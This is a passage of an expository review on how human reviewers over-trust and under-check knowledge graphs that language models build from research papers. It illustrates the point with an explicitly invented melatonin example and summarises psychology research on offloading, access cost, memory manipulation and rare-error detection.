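# Cognitive offloading and over-trust in AI-built knowledge graphs used for research synthesis

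## What an AI-built knowledge graph is and what its reviewer has to judge

A knowledge graph stores statements as a network in which nodes represent things and links represent the relations between them. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, now build these graphs from research papers. Researchers use the graphs to write research syntheses, which are accounts of what a body of studies shows as a whole. The best-known form is the systematic review. The reviewer who then has to judge the synthesis may be a co-author, a journal referee or an analyst in a health agency, and will seldom have read all the papers behind it.

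The graph spares the reviewer much of that reading. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an action or an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, as people do when they write down a phone number. Offloading is often sensible, but it becomes a problem if the reviewer also checks less and misses mistakes that reading would have caught.

### Nodes, links and provenance

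The tutorial *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph broadly, as any graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for the entities of interest and edges for the relations between them. Each edge, also called a link or triple, has a subject, a relation and an object. *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a graph that software compiled from 6.7 million computer science publications. The triple "text classification, includes, text processing" makes sense as it stands, but "cloud service, acquires, information integration" is hard to understand without the paper it came from. Reviewers therefore need each link's provenance, the record of which passage in which source it came from.

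*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) studies LinkQ, a program in which a language model turns a user's question into a formal query against a graph it did not build, such as Wikidata. A wrong answer from LinkQ can come from a badly written query even when the graph's links are correct. When a language model has built the graph, the links may be wrong too, and a correct query will return the same mistake every time.

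An invented example will serve from here on. A team collects 150 papers on melatonin and sleep in shift workers. A language model turns them into a graph of 2,000 links, about 13 per paper, and writes a synthesis from the graph. The team, the papers and all the findings in them are made up. One of the papers contains this sentence:

> In 32 night-shift nurses, 3 mg of melatonin taken before daytime sleep lengthened total sleep time by 24 minutes compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 3 to 45), with no change in alertness on the next shift.

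From it the model writes one link:

> melatonin → increases → sleep duration

The link is a fair reading of the sentence, but it omits the dose, the timing, the nurses, the placebo and the size of the effect. Without the confidence interval, nobody looking at the link can tell that the data are compatible with a gain of only three minutes. The result on alertness needs a separate link, which the model may or may not write.

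Some designers have built richer records for this reason. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of about 1.4 billion claims that researchers can reach through web interfaces. It includes "settings", the conditions under which a claim applies, and "weak points", the places where an argument most needs scrutiny. For one well-known machine learning paper, a stored weak point is that the translation results come from single runs without confidence intervals. A reviewer of the melatonin synthesis would want this kind of detail, which a bare arrow between two nodes cannot record.

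### How a language model builds the graph

A person or program first chooses the papers. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a system for generating research ideas. For each task, it keeps up to 20 of the most relevant papers whose full text it can obtain. If the melatonin team worked that way, a trial behind a paywall would drop out before extraction began.

The software then cuts each paper into pieces. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step how this works in GraphRAG, a widely used method from Microsoft. The size of the pieces is a compromise. Long pieces cost less because they need fewer calls to the language model, but the model misses more of the information near the start of each one. With short pieces, the model may never process a dose given in the methods section together with a result given six pages later.

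In the next step, extraction, the model receives a piece of text and an instruction to list the entities in it, the relations between them and a short description of each. Edge and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up news item about a chip company, NeoChip, which covers its first week of trading on an exchange and mentions that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016. The extracted relation has Quantum Systems owning NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The passage gives no end date for the ownership, and the model supplied a plausible one. Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a form of summarizing and acknowledge that the extracted relations may not appear explicitly in the text.

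The schema, which defines the kinds of node and relation a graph can contain, determines how freely the model can word its links. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (Bian, 2025) separates methods that fix the schema in advance from methods that let the model devise its own. A fixed schema makes links tidy and comparable but forces every finding into a predefined category. When the model devises the schema, it can follow each paper's wording, but the graph fills up with different names for the same thing.

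Someone has to decide which of those names mean the same thing, a task Bian calls entity alignment. GraphRAG, as Edge and colleagues ran it, matched names only when the strings were identical, which would leave "total sleep time" and "sleep duration" as two nodes with the evidence divided between them. In *KGGen*, Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to decide. Their program pools the links from all the texts and converts them to lower case. It then gives the model the whole list of entities and prompts it for one group of names that mean the same thing. A further call to the model approves or rejects the group. If the group passes, the model labels it, and the cycle repeats until several attempts in a row produce nothing. The program then checks the leftover names in batches against the existing groups. In one graph, "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" appeared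 separately, but Mo and colleagues say they belong together.

They also report that the program still sometimes merges too much or too little. In the melatonin graph, merging too much might put melatonin tablets and the hormone that the body secretes at night in a single node. That node would then have both a link showing that bright light lowers melatonin and links from trials of the tablet, and a reader following the arrows could move from the hormone to the tablet without noticing.

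Once the names agree, the software merges identical links. GraphRAG counts the duplicates and stores the total as the link's weight. The weight is a count of extractions, though it looks like a measure of support. A single trial that reports its result in the abstract, the results section and the discussion can add three to the weight.

The source of each item has to be recorded during extraction, while the passage is still in the language model's input. Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026), in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*, built a graph of 49 machine learning models used in materials science. They told the language model to give evidence for every item, either a quotation or a pointer to a section, and stored that evidence as an annotation on the link. For example, one link records that a model has seven layers, and its annotation points to a table in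 the source paper's appendix.

Beer and colleagues also automatically checked the finished graph against a set of rules. One rule required every pretraining run to have at least one dataset. The entry for a model called AlchemBERT had none, so the language model went back to the sources and added one, and the entry then passed. But the check did not cover whether this was the right dataset. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can satisfy every rule and still be incomplete or false.

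Last, the model writes prose from the graph. GraphRAG divides the nodes into communities, which are groups of closely linked nodes, and has the model summarize each one. If a community is too large for the model to process at once, the program adds the links between the best-connected nodes first and stops when it runs out of space. It then builds summaries of larger communities, using the shorter summaries of the communities within them where the full detail doesn't fit. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from the summaries, scores each for helpfulness, discards those that score zero and combines the rest, best first, until no more fit. A lone trial reporting that melatonin left nurses groggy on the drive home would have few links, so it could be missing from the synthesis even if it was extracted and sourced correctly.

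Researchers can already buy tools of this general kind. Elicit extracts data from up to 40,000 papers per review into tables, linking each value to the quotation, table or figure it came from. It also writes reports with in-text citations, each drawing on up to 200 papers. The Bookshelf in Microsoft's Discovery platform uses GraphRAG to turn a customer's documents, including scientific literature, into a knowledge graph that AI agents can query. It skips unsupported file types. Causaly advertises a graph of cause-and-effect relations, with eight relationship types, that drug researchers explore as branching diagrams and networks (*Get a complete picture of the biomedical landscape*). Other systems, such as Kosmos, run the whole investigation themselves. According to Rodriques and Hinks (*Kosmos*, 2025), it reads 1,500 papers in a run.

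### What the reviewer may have to judge

"Check the graph" can mean several different jobs, and a reviewer who does one of them well may not have touched the others.

The narrowest judgment is whether each link fairly represents its source passage. Provenance makes this check possible but doesn't replace it, because a link can misread a passage that is quoted accurately. In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) present a searchable store of 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers, in which every claim carries a verbatim quotation and the paper's permanent identifier. They say this makes claims traceable but leaves open whether a claim interprets its source correctly.

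A link can be true without matching its source. In the human validation that Tsaneva and colleagues describe, people typically mark each link true or false. An expert could rightly mark "melatonin increases sleep duration" as true from general knowledge, even if the cited paper never measured sleep duration. In a synthesis, that link is an error because it credits the paper with a finding it doesn't contain. Tsaneva and colleagues add that human checking scales badly. Even for the small melatonin graph, checking 2,000 links at three minutes each would take 100 hours.

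The reviewer also has to judge whether the graph leaves out anything important. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who studied people checking AI-extracted data, treat completeness as separate from the accuracy of individual answers. Checking the links in a graph can't show what is missing, so the reviewer has to start from the papers, or from a fresh search for papers, and look for what should be there. Mo and colleagues tested their program this way, starting from the articles. They took 15 verified facts from each of 100 short articles and looked for each fact in the graph made from that article. With GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, an average of 66 percent of the facts could be recovered.

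The reviewer also has to judge the conclusions. Suppose the melatonin synthesis states that melatonin improves sleep in shift workers and thereby makes their work safer. Sixty links support the claim about sleep, and all are faithful to their sources. But they trace back to only nine trials, so the claim looks better supported than it would if the reviewer saw nine trials instead of sixty links. None of the trials recorded accidents or mistakes at work, so the safety claim has no support. The quality of the trials also matters, because a faithful link to a badly run trial is still weak evidence. To notice these problems, the reviewer has to consider how many trials there were, what they measured and how well they were run, which is hard to do from a diagram of arrows.

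### Trust, reliance and the question for the reviewer

The melatonin graph is an external representation, meaning a structure outside the head, such as a list, table or diagram, that holds information used in thinking. A reviewer can use the graph to look up which trials measured alertness without remembering, or ever having known. Nobody can hold 150 papers in mind, so some offloading is unavoidable. The important question is whether reviewers offload their judgement as well as the facts.

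Irons and colleagues distinguish trust, a belief or attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is whether a person accepts or rejects the system's output. Trust can change without a change in reliance. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text that a language model had written, once with ordinary source citations and once with an interface that broke the text into claims and marked the unsupported ones. The researchers trusted the model less with the detailed interface, but they relied on its text just as much, judging by how much they changed it. So a reviewer's statement that AI output needs careful handling is poor evidence that the reviewer handles it that way.

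Over-trust means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who accepted all 2,000 melatonin links when 100 of them misstated their sources would be over-trusting the system, however sceptical they felt about AI.

Having a graph may make reviewers check less, and knowing that an AI built it may also affect how much they check. A direct test of the first effect would compare reviewers who have a graph with reviewers who have only the papers. To isolate the second, both groups would need the same graph with the same errors, and one group would believe that a colleague had compiled it. The remedy depends on which effect is at work. If any ready-made structure reduces checking, a graph built by a careful human team needs the same precautions as the melatonin graph, and an "AI-generated" label will do little to help.

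## What people gain and give up when an external structure does part of the work

Most of the evidence on ready-made structures comes from experiments without AI. Psychologists gave people puzzles, word lists and a video recorder to program, and varied how much of the work an external representation did for them. People did gain from this help, which explains why a reviewer would want the melatonin graph.

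### Why a diagram can be easier to use than the same facts in sentences

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if the same conclusions are also equally quick and easy to reach from both. A diagram and a paragraph can therefore hold the same information but take very different amounts of work to use.

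Larkin and Simon's main example is a physics problem with three pulleys, some ropes and two weights. The task is to find the ratio of the weights at which the system balances. They wrote the problem as a list of short statements, added four rules of mechanics, and traced how a simple program would solve it by reading through the list. Reaching the answer, five to one, takes seven steps. No step is hard, but each uses facts from different places in the list, and the program has to look at 138 items in all. The steps that require the most searching are those that depend on something being absent. Before concluding that a single rope carries a weight, the program must go through every statement to confirm that no other rope holds it.

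In the diagram version, all the facts about an object sit at that object's location. The program moves from each object to its neighbours and never has more than two to consider, so it does almost no searching. It also doesn't need the labels that the list uses to show that two statements refer to the same weight. A drawing can supply facts that the text leaves out. For example, a written problem about two parallel lines crossed by a third may mention none of the eight angles they form, but anyone who draws the lines can see them all.

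Larkin and Simon counted a program's steps rather than timing people, so their counts measure the work a representation requires under their assumptions about attention. They say a diagram helps only if it places facts the reader needs at the same time near each other and the reader knows how to use it.

A reviewer using the melatonin graph can expect to save time in a similar way. To find out which outcomes the trials measured, the reviewer follows the links from the melatonin node, which is far quicker than leafing through 150 papers. The reviewer saves less time if the software left "total sleep time" and "sleep duration" as separate nodes, because the reviewer then has to match labels again.

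A more serious problem is that the graph doesn't hold the same information as the papers, whereas Larkin and Simon compare representations that do. In the pulley diagram, a missing rope means that there is no rope. In the melatonin graph, a missing link between melatonin and accidents at work might mean that no trial recorded accidents, or that a trial did and the language model failed to extract the result. The two cases look identical on the screen, so the reviewer can't safely conclude from a missing link that the papers report no result.

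### When the objects enforce the rules

An external representation can carry rules as well as facts. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) had 18 students solve three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes between three places. In all three versions, players could move only one object at a time, put an object only where it would be the largest, and take only the largest object from any place.

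With oranges on plates, the students had to memorise all three rules. With rings on poles, they could take only the largest ring because it was always on top of the stack. With full cups of coffee, the objects also enforced the rule about where to put things, because a small cup set on a larger one would spill. The students solved the coffee version faster than the oranges version, with fewer moves and fewer errors. Nobody broke a rule that the objects enforced. Results for the rings version fell in between, though the difference from the coffee version was not statistically significant.

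Zhang and Norman offer two explanations. A player can see whether a move is legal without remembering the rule, which leaves more mental capacity for planning. The cups may also have suggested a good strategy, getting the smallest object into its final place before the others. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games but in only 11 of the 18 games with oranges. The external rules seem to have helped people plan here, at least while the cups were on the table, so such rules don't always make people plan less.

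A graph's schema can spare a reviewer from checking for some kinds of error. If the schema allows only "increases", "decreases" and "does not change" between a drug and an outcome, the reviewer doesn't need to look for nonsensical relations between them. But the schema can't stop a language model from writing "increases" where the paper reports a decrease. The reviewer has to keep track of which errors the software prevents and which are still possible, and a tidy display does little to help with this.

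### Starting from a map that other people made

Fisher, Counts and Kittur (2012), in *Distributed Sensemaking*, studied people who took over a structure from strangers, which is closer to the reviewer's position. Participants organised web search results into "knowledge maps". According to Carnegie Mellon University's press release on the study, *Picking the Brains of Strangers Improves Efforts To Make Sense of Online Information* (2012), each of 21 Microsoft employees made three maps on different subjects: one from scratch, one based on a single stranger's map, and one based on a map that four people had revised in turn.

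The participants worked fastest with the much-revised map and rated its quality and helpfulness highest. They preferred starting from scratch to starting from one stranger's map. A map's organisation helped them more than its content, especially when their goals differed from those of the people before them. For example, someone planning a garden in a different climate can reuse another person's heading "design ideas" but not their list of seeds.

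The participants gave these ratings themselves, so the ratings don't establish that the maps were more accurate or complete. A reviewer should worry more about another result from Fisher and colleagues, who recorded where people looked. The more people had already worked on a map, the less time new users spent on individual items and the more they spent on labels and other structure. Reading this way is sensible for learning how a subject is organized, but it makes a wrong item harder to find.

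In that experiment, good organisation was also a sign that several people had worked on the content. But a language model can produce clear labels and neat groups on its first attempt, so the melatonin graph could look like a map that four people had revised, even though nobody had revised it. The press release suggested that automated methods might one day make new maps look more like heavily revised ones.

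### How people decide whether to look

People offload when they believe it is more efficient than relying on their own abilities, according to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, which summarises a review by Risko and Gilbert (2016). Some of these beliefs are well founded. Most people can remember five or six numbers but would do better to write down 47. People also misjudge their own abilities, though, so they write down things they would have remembered, or rely on memory and forget. A reviewer who is wrongly sure of what a trial found sees no reason to open the report.

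The other influence is access cost, the time and effort needed to look something up. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, found that differences of about a second can matter. In their main experiment, 72 students programmed a simulated video recorder to record television shows. Each show had a start time, an end time, a day and a channel, and a window on the screen held all four details. The students worked under three conditions, with 24 in each:

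| What the students had to do to get a detail | Estimated time to look it up | Estimated time to recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at an open window | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 to 1 second |
| Click on a grey box that covered the detail | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 0.5 to 1 second |
| Recall it, after passing a memory test on the show (clicking still possible) | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds |

Everyone continued until they had programmed each show correctly twice in a row, so a mistake meant staying longer. Nobody needed to make a mistake, because the right answer was always available. Yet students with the open window and students with the grey boxes both needed more attempts than those who had memorised the details.

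The students who had to click a grey box to see a show's details did so 293 times in 223 correct attempts. That is about 1.3 clicks per attempt, though each show had four details to get right. They clicked most often just before entering a detail and almost never just afterwards to check it. Gray and Fu argue that a half-remembered detail comes to mind before people can reach the box, so they use the memory without deciding to.

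Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight more students who had the open window, to learn how often people look when looking is easy. These students checked the details 4.3 times as often as the grey-box students had. That ratio is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the group was small, the grey-box students were in a different experiment, and the comparison is between glances and clicks. In the main experiment, the grey-box students did not need significantly more attempts than the students with the open window. Gray and Fu's results are decent evidence that people look less when looking is harder, but much weaker evidence that an extra second leads to more errors.

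Checking a source can take the melatonin reviewer more effort. If clicking a link brings up the quoted sentence, the reviewer is in roughly the same position as the students with the grey boxes. If the graph gives only the paper's title, the reviewer has to find the file, perhaps get past a publisher's login, and search for the sentence, which can take minutes. Gray and Fu expected people to rely on memory even more in such cases, and mention control-room operators who must cross the floor to read a display.

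That step goes beyond their data, which cover choices people make in about a second without reflection. Opening a paper is a deliberate decision, and a conscientious reviewer may well make the effort, at least for the first fifty links.

In another way the reviewer is worse off than the students. Students who didn't click fell back on a weak memory of the right answer, but a reviewer who has never read the trial can fall back only on a general idea of what melatonin does.

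### What people remember when the aid is gone

The best-known study of offloading and memory is by Sparrow and colleagues (2011). In one of their four experiments, participants typed facts into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would be erased. Nobody could consult the file during the memory test. The participants who expected the facts to be erased remembered more of them.

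The paper has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, from 2018, which it classes as a failure. The effect went in the original direction but was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.45 with all the data pooled). The entry treats the paper as a whole, so it is a reason for general caution but doesn't settle whether the recall result holds up. Another replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tests a separate claim in the paper, that hard trivia questions make people think of computers.

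Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced the difference in recall between saved and deleted information, but only when a practice round had shown participants that saving worked. People seem to stop trying to remember information once they have reason to trust the external store. A few correct look-ups in a knowledge graph on the first morning might give a reviewer enough reason to do the same.

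In experiments with word lists, students recalled fewer words when they expected to have their notes during the test. In two of these experiments, each with 64 students, they listened to 20 words, wrote every word down and put the sheet in a folder. For three rounds they could take the sheet out during the test. In the fourth round they could not, and only half of them knew this before they heard the words. Students who were warned recalled 49 percent of the words in one experiment and 51 percent in the other, compared with 36 and 35 percent for students who expected to have the sheet. In a later experiment with 192 students, the figures were 54 and 30 percent.

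Students who counted on the sheet did much worse on the first words of the list, which people normally keep in mind by repeating them to themselves, but no worse on the last few. In the later experiment, some students saw one word in large red type among the white ones, and those who counted on the sheet recalled it nearly as well as those who had the warning. People seem to give up the deliberate effort to remember but still retain anything striking. A reviewer relying on the graph might remember the trial that left nurses groggy on the drive home and forget that most of the other trials had fewer than 40 participants.

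All these students wrote the words down themselves, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished graph recorded none of its contents. The experiments therefore apply more to the team that read the papers and then filed them away than to a referee who never opened them and so cannot forget their contents.

Saving material externally can also help people remember what they study next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments in which students studied one file of words and then another. They remembered more of the new file if they had saved the old one instead of closing it. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters told them the saved copy might not be accessible. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports the same benefit in three further experiments, though in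 one of them participants had worse memory for the verbal material they had saved. On this evidence, a reviewer who trusts the graph to keep the sleep results should find it easier to take in the results on alertness.

Recent work on reminders is less encouraging. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports two online experiments by Fellers and Storm, with 108 and 280 participants. People had to remember two extra tasks while working on a word task, such as pressing the space bar at any word with three syllables. Some had a bold on-screen reminder for one of the extra tasks. They almost never forgot that task, but they did no better on the other than people without a reminder, and in the larger experiment they did worse.

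Then everyone repeated the task without reminders. The people who had used reminders remembered less than those who had worked without them from the start. Fellers and Storm conclude that people who used reminders missed the practice that teaches them to remember on their own.

The experiments were short and tested remembering to act rather than judging evidence. But reviewers also need to remember to act whenever they notice an odd link and mean to come back to it.

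### Calculators, writing and when offloading is the right choice

People have long worried that new tools would weaken thinking, and with earlier tools this mostly hasn't happened. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets out the contrary evidence. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 classroom studies of calculators, and Ellington (2003) pooled 54. Both reviews concluded that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Plato objected to writing for much the same reasons that people now object to AI, but few would say that literacy has made anyone think less well.

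Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults that found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. This is only an association, and it may arise because people stop using their devices as their cognition declines. But in another study they cite, habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

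The calculator studies are good evidence against the idea that offloading weakens thinking in general, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a reviewer will catch errors. They measured what students could do, and a student loses little by accepting a calculator's answer, because it is correct for the keys they pressed. If they press a wrong key, they can often catch the mistake with a rough estimate. A reviewer can't use a rough estimate to discover that a trial gave melatonin before daytime sleep rather than before a night shift.

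Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might break the pattern because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, whereas language models also take over composing the thought. An AI-built knowledge graph does some of both. It keeps 2,000 links in order, but by the time the reviewer sees a link, the model has also interpreted the source text, for example by treating a sentence about 32 nurses as "melatonin increases sleep duration."

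Whether offloading is the right choice depends first on how often the store is wrong and how long a check takes. Suppose that 5 percent of the melatonin links misstate their sources and that each check takes three minutes. The reviewer will then spend about an hour to find each wrong link, assuming that checking a wrong link always exposes the error. If the quoted passage appears beside the link and a check takes 30 seconds, the time falls to ten minutes.

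How much time a link is worth checking for also depends on how the link is used. An hour is too long if no conclusion relies on it, but very little if a health agency will use it to decide whether to recommend melatonin to nurses.

Whether to rely on the graph also depends on the reviewer's task. A reviewer can sensibly use it to look up which trials measured alertness, provided that someone has checked for missing trials in another way, but needs to read the papers to judge the quality of those trials. For the claim about sleep, the reviewer can use the graph to find the nine trials behind it and then read them.

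### Two predictions for the reviewer

The first prediction is that someone who reviews the synthesis with the graph at hand will remember less of the papers' content than someone who read the papers expecting to work without it. If both had to answer questions about doses, sample sizes and comparison groups without the graph, the reviewer who relied on it should do worse, especially on details that don't stand out.

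Reviewers who remember a detail from a study can notice an error in it without looking for one. If the synthesis gives a dose as 30 mg, a reviewer who remembers 3 mg will stop to check, while one with no memory of the trial will notice only if 30 mg looks odd in itself. This is an extrapolation from the recall experiments, which did not test whether people notice when someone has altered the stored list.

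The second prediction is that reviewers will open fewer sources as the sources become harder to reach, and that even extra effort designers would consider trivial will cause some of the drop. This should hold within a single graph as well as between graphs. Reviewers will check links that show their passage on a click more often than links to a scanned PDF or a paywalled paper, even when the hard-to-reach papers matter more to the conclusion. Errors from those papers would then be the most likely to survive the review. The prediction would be wrong if reviewers opened sources equally often whether the passage was one click or five minutes away.

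## Why people miss errors in a record they rely on

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), researchers secretly added a word to lists that students had typed moments before, and most of the students failed to notice. Someone who remembered what went into the list should have noticed the change.

### A word added to the file

In the first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. After each list, the researcher switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. The screen then came back on, and the student used the file to help write down the words they had heard, rating how sure they were of each from 0 to 100 percent. The researcher left the first three lists unchanged. While the student was counting after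 the fourth, the researcher typed an extra word into the file, either at the top of the list or in the middle.

All 72 students wrote down the extra word, but this is weak evidence by itself, because they had no reason not to copy it and 19 of them gave it a confidence of zero. The confidence ratings are more informative. They averaged 79 percent for the extra word when it was in the middle of the list, 46 percent when it was at the top, and 89 percent for words the students had really heard.

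The researchers then asked three open questions, the last of which was whether anything had stood out in the final list. When the extra word was in the middle of the list, 42 percent of students were completely sure they had heard it and mentioned nothing odd in any of their answers, compared with 25 percent when it was at the top. The researchers then admitted that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 28 percent identified it when it was in the middle and 53 percent when it was at the top, though guessing would have succeeded about 5 percent of the time. Everyone who chose wrongly rejected a word they had actually heard.

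In the second experiment, forty students did the same task, with the extra word always in the middle of the list, and then took a surprise memory test without the file. For each word, they said whether it had been on the final list. They said yes to the extra word 60 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for real words from that list and 2.5 percent for new words. The gap between 60 and 66 percent was too small to distinguish from chance. Many students therefore seemed to remember hearing a word that nobody had read out. If the same thing happens with links, a reviewer who accepts a false one may later remember it as something from the papers, and then their memory couldn't serve as an independent check on the graph.

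In the third experiment, with 120 students, Risko and colleagues changed the first test so that nobody could simply copy out the file. The students could still consult the file while they saw words one at a time and rated each from "definitely not" to "definitely" presented. They accepted the extra word 78 percent of the time when it was in the middle and 77 percent when it was at the top, usually answering "definitely". They accepted 98 percent of the real words. Later, without the file, 45 percent (middle) and 50 percent (top) still accepted the extra word, compared with 70 percent for real words and 4 percent for new ones. The students could therefore tell the extra word from the real ones to some extent from memory, but when the researchers asked them to pick it out, only 18 percent (middle) and 27 percent (top) succeeded.

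The exact percentages are unreliable because each student was given only one extra word. Mean confidence in a mid-list word was 79 percent in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second, even though the procedure up to that point was the same. The word's position mattered in the first experiment but hardly at all in the third. In all three experiments, though, around half of the students or more accepted a word they had never heard.

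### Why people accept what they find in the file

Anyone who consults their own notes has to decide whether to accept that the notes say what they originally wrote. Risko and colleagues, following the philosopher Arango-Muñoz, call this the endorsement problem. It is separate from the decision to use the notes. A reviewer who has sensibly decided to work from the melatonin graph still has to decide whether to believe each link.

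The third experiment suggests how much the file influenced students' decisions to accept a new word. They accepted new words about 78 percent of the time when the words were in their file, and about 4 percent of the time without the file. The comparison isn't quite fair. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, point out that almost every word in the test with the file is genuine, so people may just get into the habit of answering "definitely".

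Risko and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is weak encoding. As in the earlier recall experiments, people who count on a record remember less of it, so they have little to compare it with. Second, when they don't recognise a word, they can attribute that to having relied on the file instead of their memory. Third, they believe files are reliable, as files normally are and as the three untouched lists had just been. The experiments didn't separate these causes, which probably strengthen each other.

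All three could affect a member of the melatonin team who read some of the papers months ago. Suppose the graph contains the false link "melatonin → increases → alertness". The team member doesn't recall any such finding, which ought to be a warning. But nobody remembers 2,000 links, and the last dozen they looked up were fine, so not recalling this one seems normal.

In all three experiments, the students were still less sure, on average, of the extra word than of the real ones, although in the first experiment the difference for mid-list words was small and depended on the statistical test. In the third experiment, students who accepted an extra word in mid-list took about 1.6 seconds to answer, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same position. They seem to have hesitated before accepting it. If a reviewer can only mark a link "right" or "wrong", that kind of hesitation isn't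 recorded.

### What a warning changes

In their first experiment, Pereira and colleagues repeated the procedure with 32 students, who accepted the extra word on the fourth list 94 percent of the time. The researchers then named the word, said they had typed it into the file, gave the students a fifth list, and again added a word. This time 72 percent accepted it.

A drop like that could come from practice, so the second experiment, online with 160 people, included a group that received no warning. Participants typed only the words they believed they had been shown. The share who included the extra word fell from 78 to 41 percent among those who were warned, but only from 65 to 58 percent among the others. Warned participants included real words 93 percent of the time before the warning and 90 percent after, so they had become better at telling false items from true ones, not simply more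 suspicious of the whole file. Still, about two in five of them accepted a false word minutes after learning that someone had tampered with their list.

The third experiment, with another 160 people, examined the role of effort. Before the fourth list, the researchers told half of the participants that they would not have the file. Everyone got it anyway, with a word added. Of those who had not expected the file, 44 percent included the extra word, compared with 66 percent of the rest. Those not expecting the file had probably worked harder to remember the list, though Pereira and colleagues note that unexpectedly getting it may itself have made them suspicious.

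Pereira and colleagues explain these results with an existing model of how people decide whether to report a memory. In this model, a person accepts an item if it feels right or familiar enough to pass a threshold. When a record has always been reliable, people set the threshold low and accept even unfamiliar items. A warning may raise the threshold. Trying harder to remember may make the real items feel more familiar, so that a false one stands out.

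If the threshold goes too high, people will start to reject correct items too. Both online experiments show signs of this. In the second experiment, people who spotted the extra word on the fourth list had accepted only 80 percent of the real words on the first three lists, while people who missed it had accepted 93 percent. In the third, the figures were 78 and 92 percent. The people who caught the false word seem to have been stricter all along and to have rejected more real words as a result.

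For this reason, measuring a reviewer's performance requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as wrong. A reviewer who rejected all 2,000 melatonin links would have a perfect detection rate, but the review would not help anyone tell correct links from wrong ones.

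Pereira and colleagues tested a warning about a named word in the person's own file, but not a general one such as "this file may contain errors". People who received the warning accepted fewer false words than the others did, but reported relying on the file no less. Asking reviewers how much they rely on the graph may therefore fail to show whether a warning has worked.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

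Errors are also rare in a reliable record, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture and say whether it is there. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), using displays somewhat like airport baggage scans, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

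Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. People may give up the search sooner, demand stronger evidence before saying yes, or pay less attention to the features of a target they rarely see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, favour a simpler explanation, that people see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 adults to look for tools among other objects. Ten could not correct an answer, and their misses rose from 10 percent when half of the displays held a tool to 31 percent when only 2 percent did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their misses rose from 4 percent to 10 percent, which was not statistically significant in so small a group.

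On this account, a reviewer who spends a minute on each link and can go back to change a verdict is unlikely to miss errors just because they are rare. Fleck and Mitroff make the same point about radiologists, who typically take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, and they cite a large study in which rarity didn't affect radiologists' accuracy.

Later work suggests their explanation is incomplete. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to get rid of the effect. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at did not reduce it. The paper also cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

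The effect appears even in tasks that involve no searching. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who judged pictures of single blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells, even though the experimenters had told them the rate. Taking a majority vote of seven students increased the miss rate. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but each student was slightly more likely to be wrong about the cancerous cells.

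Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One in five cells was cancerous, and people who gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells. They missed fewer when half of the practice cells mixed in with the real ones were cancerous, but raised more false alarms. Participants had no time limit, so haste is a poor explanation for their errors.

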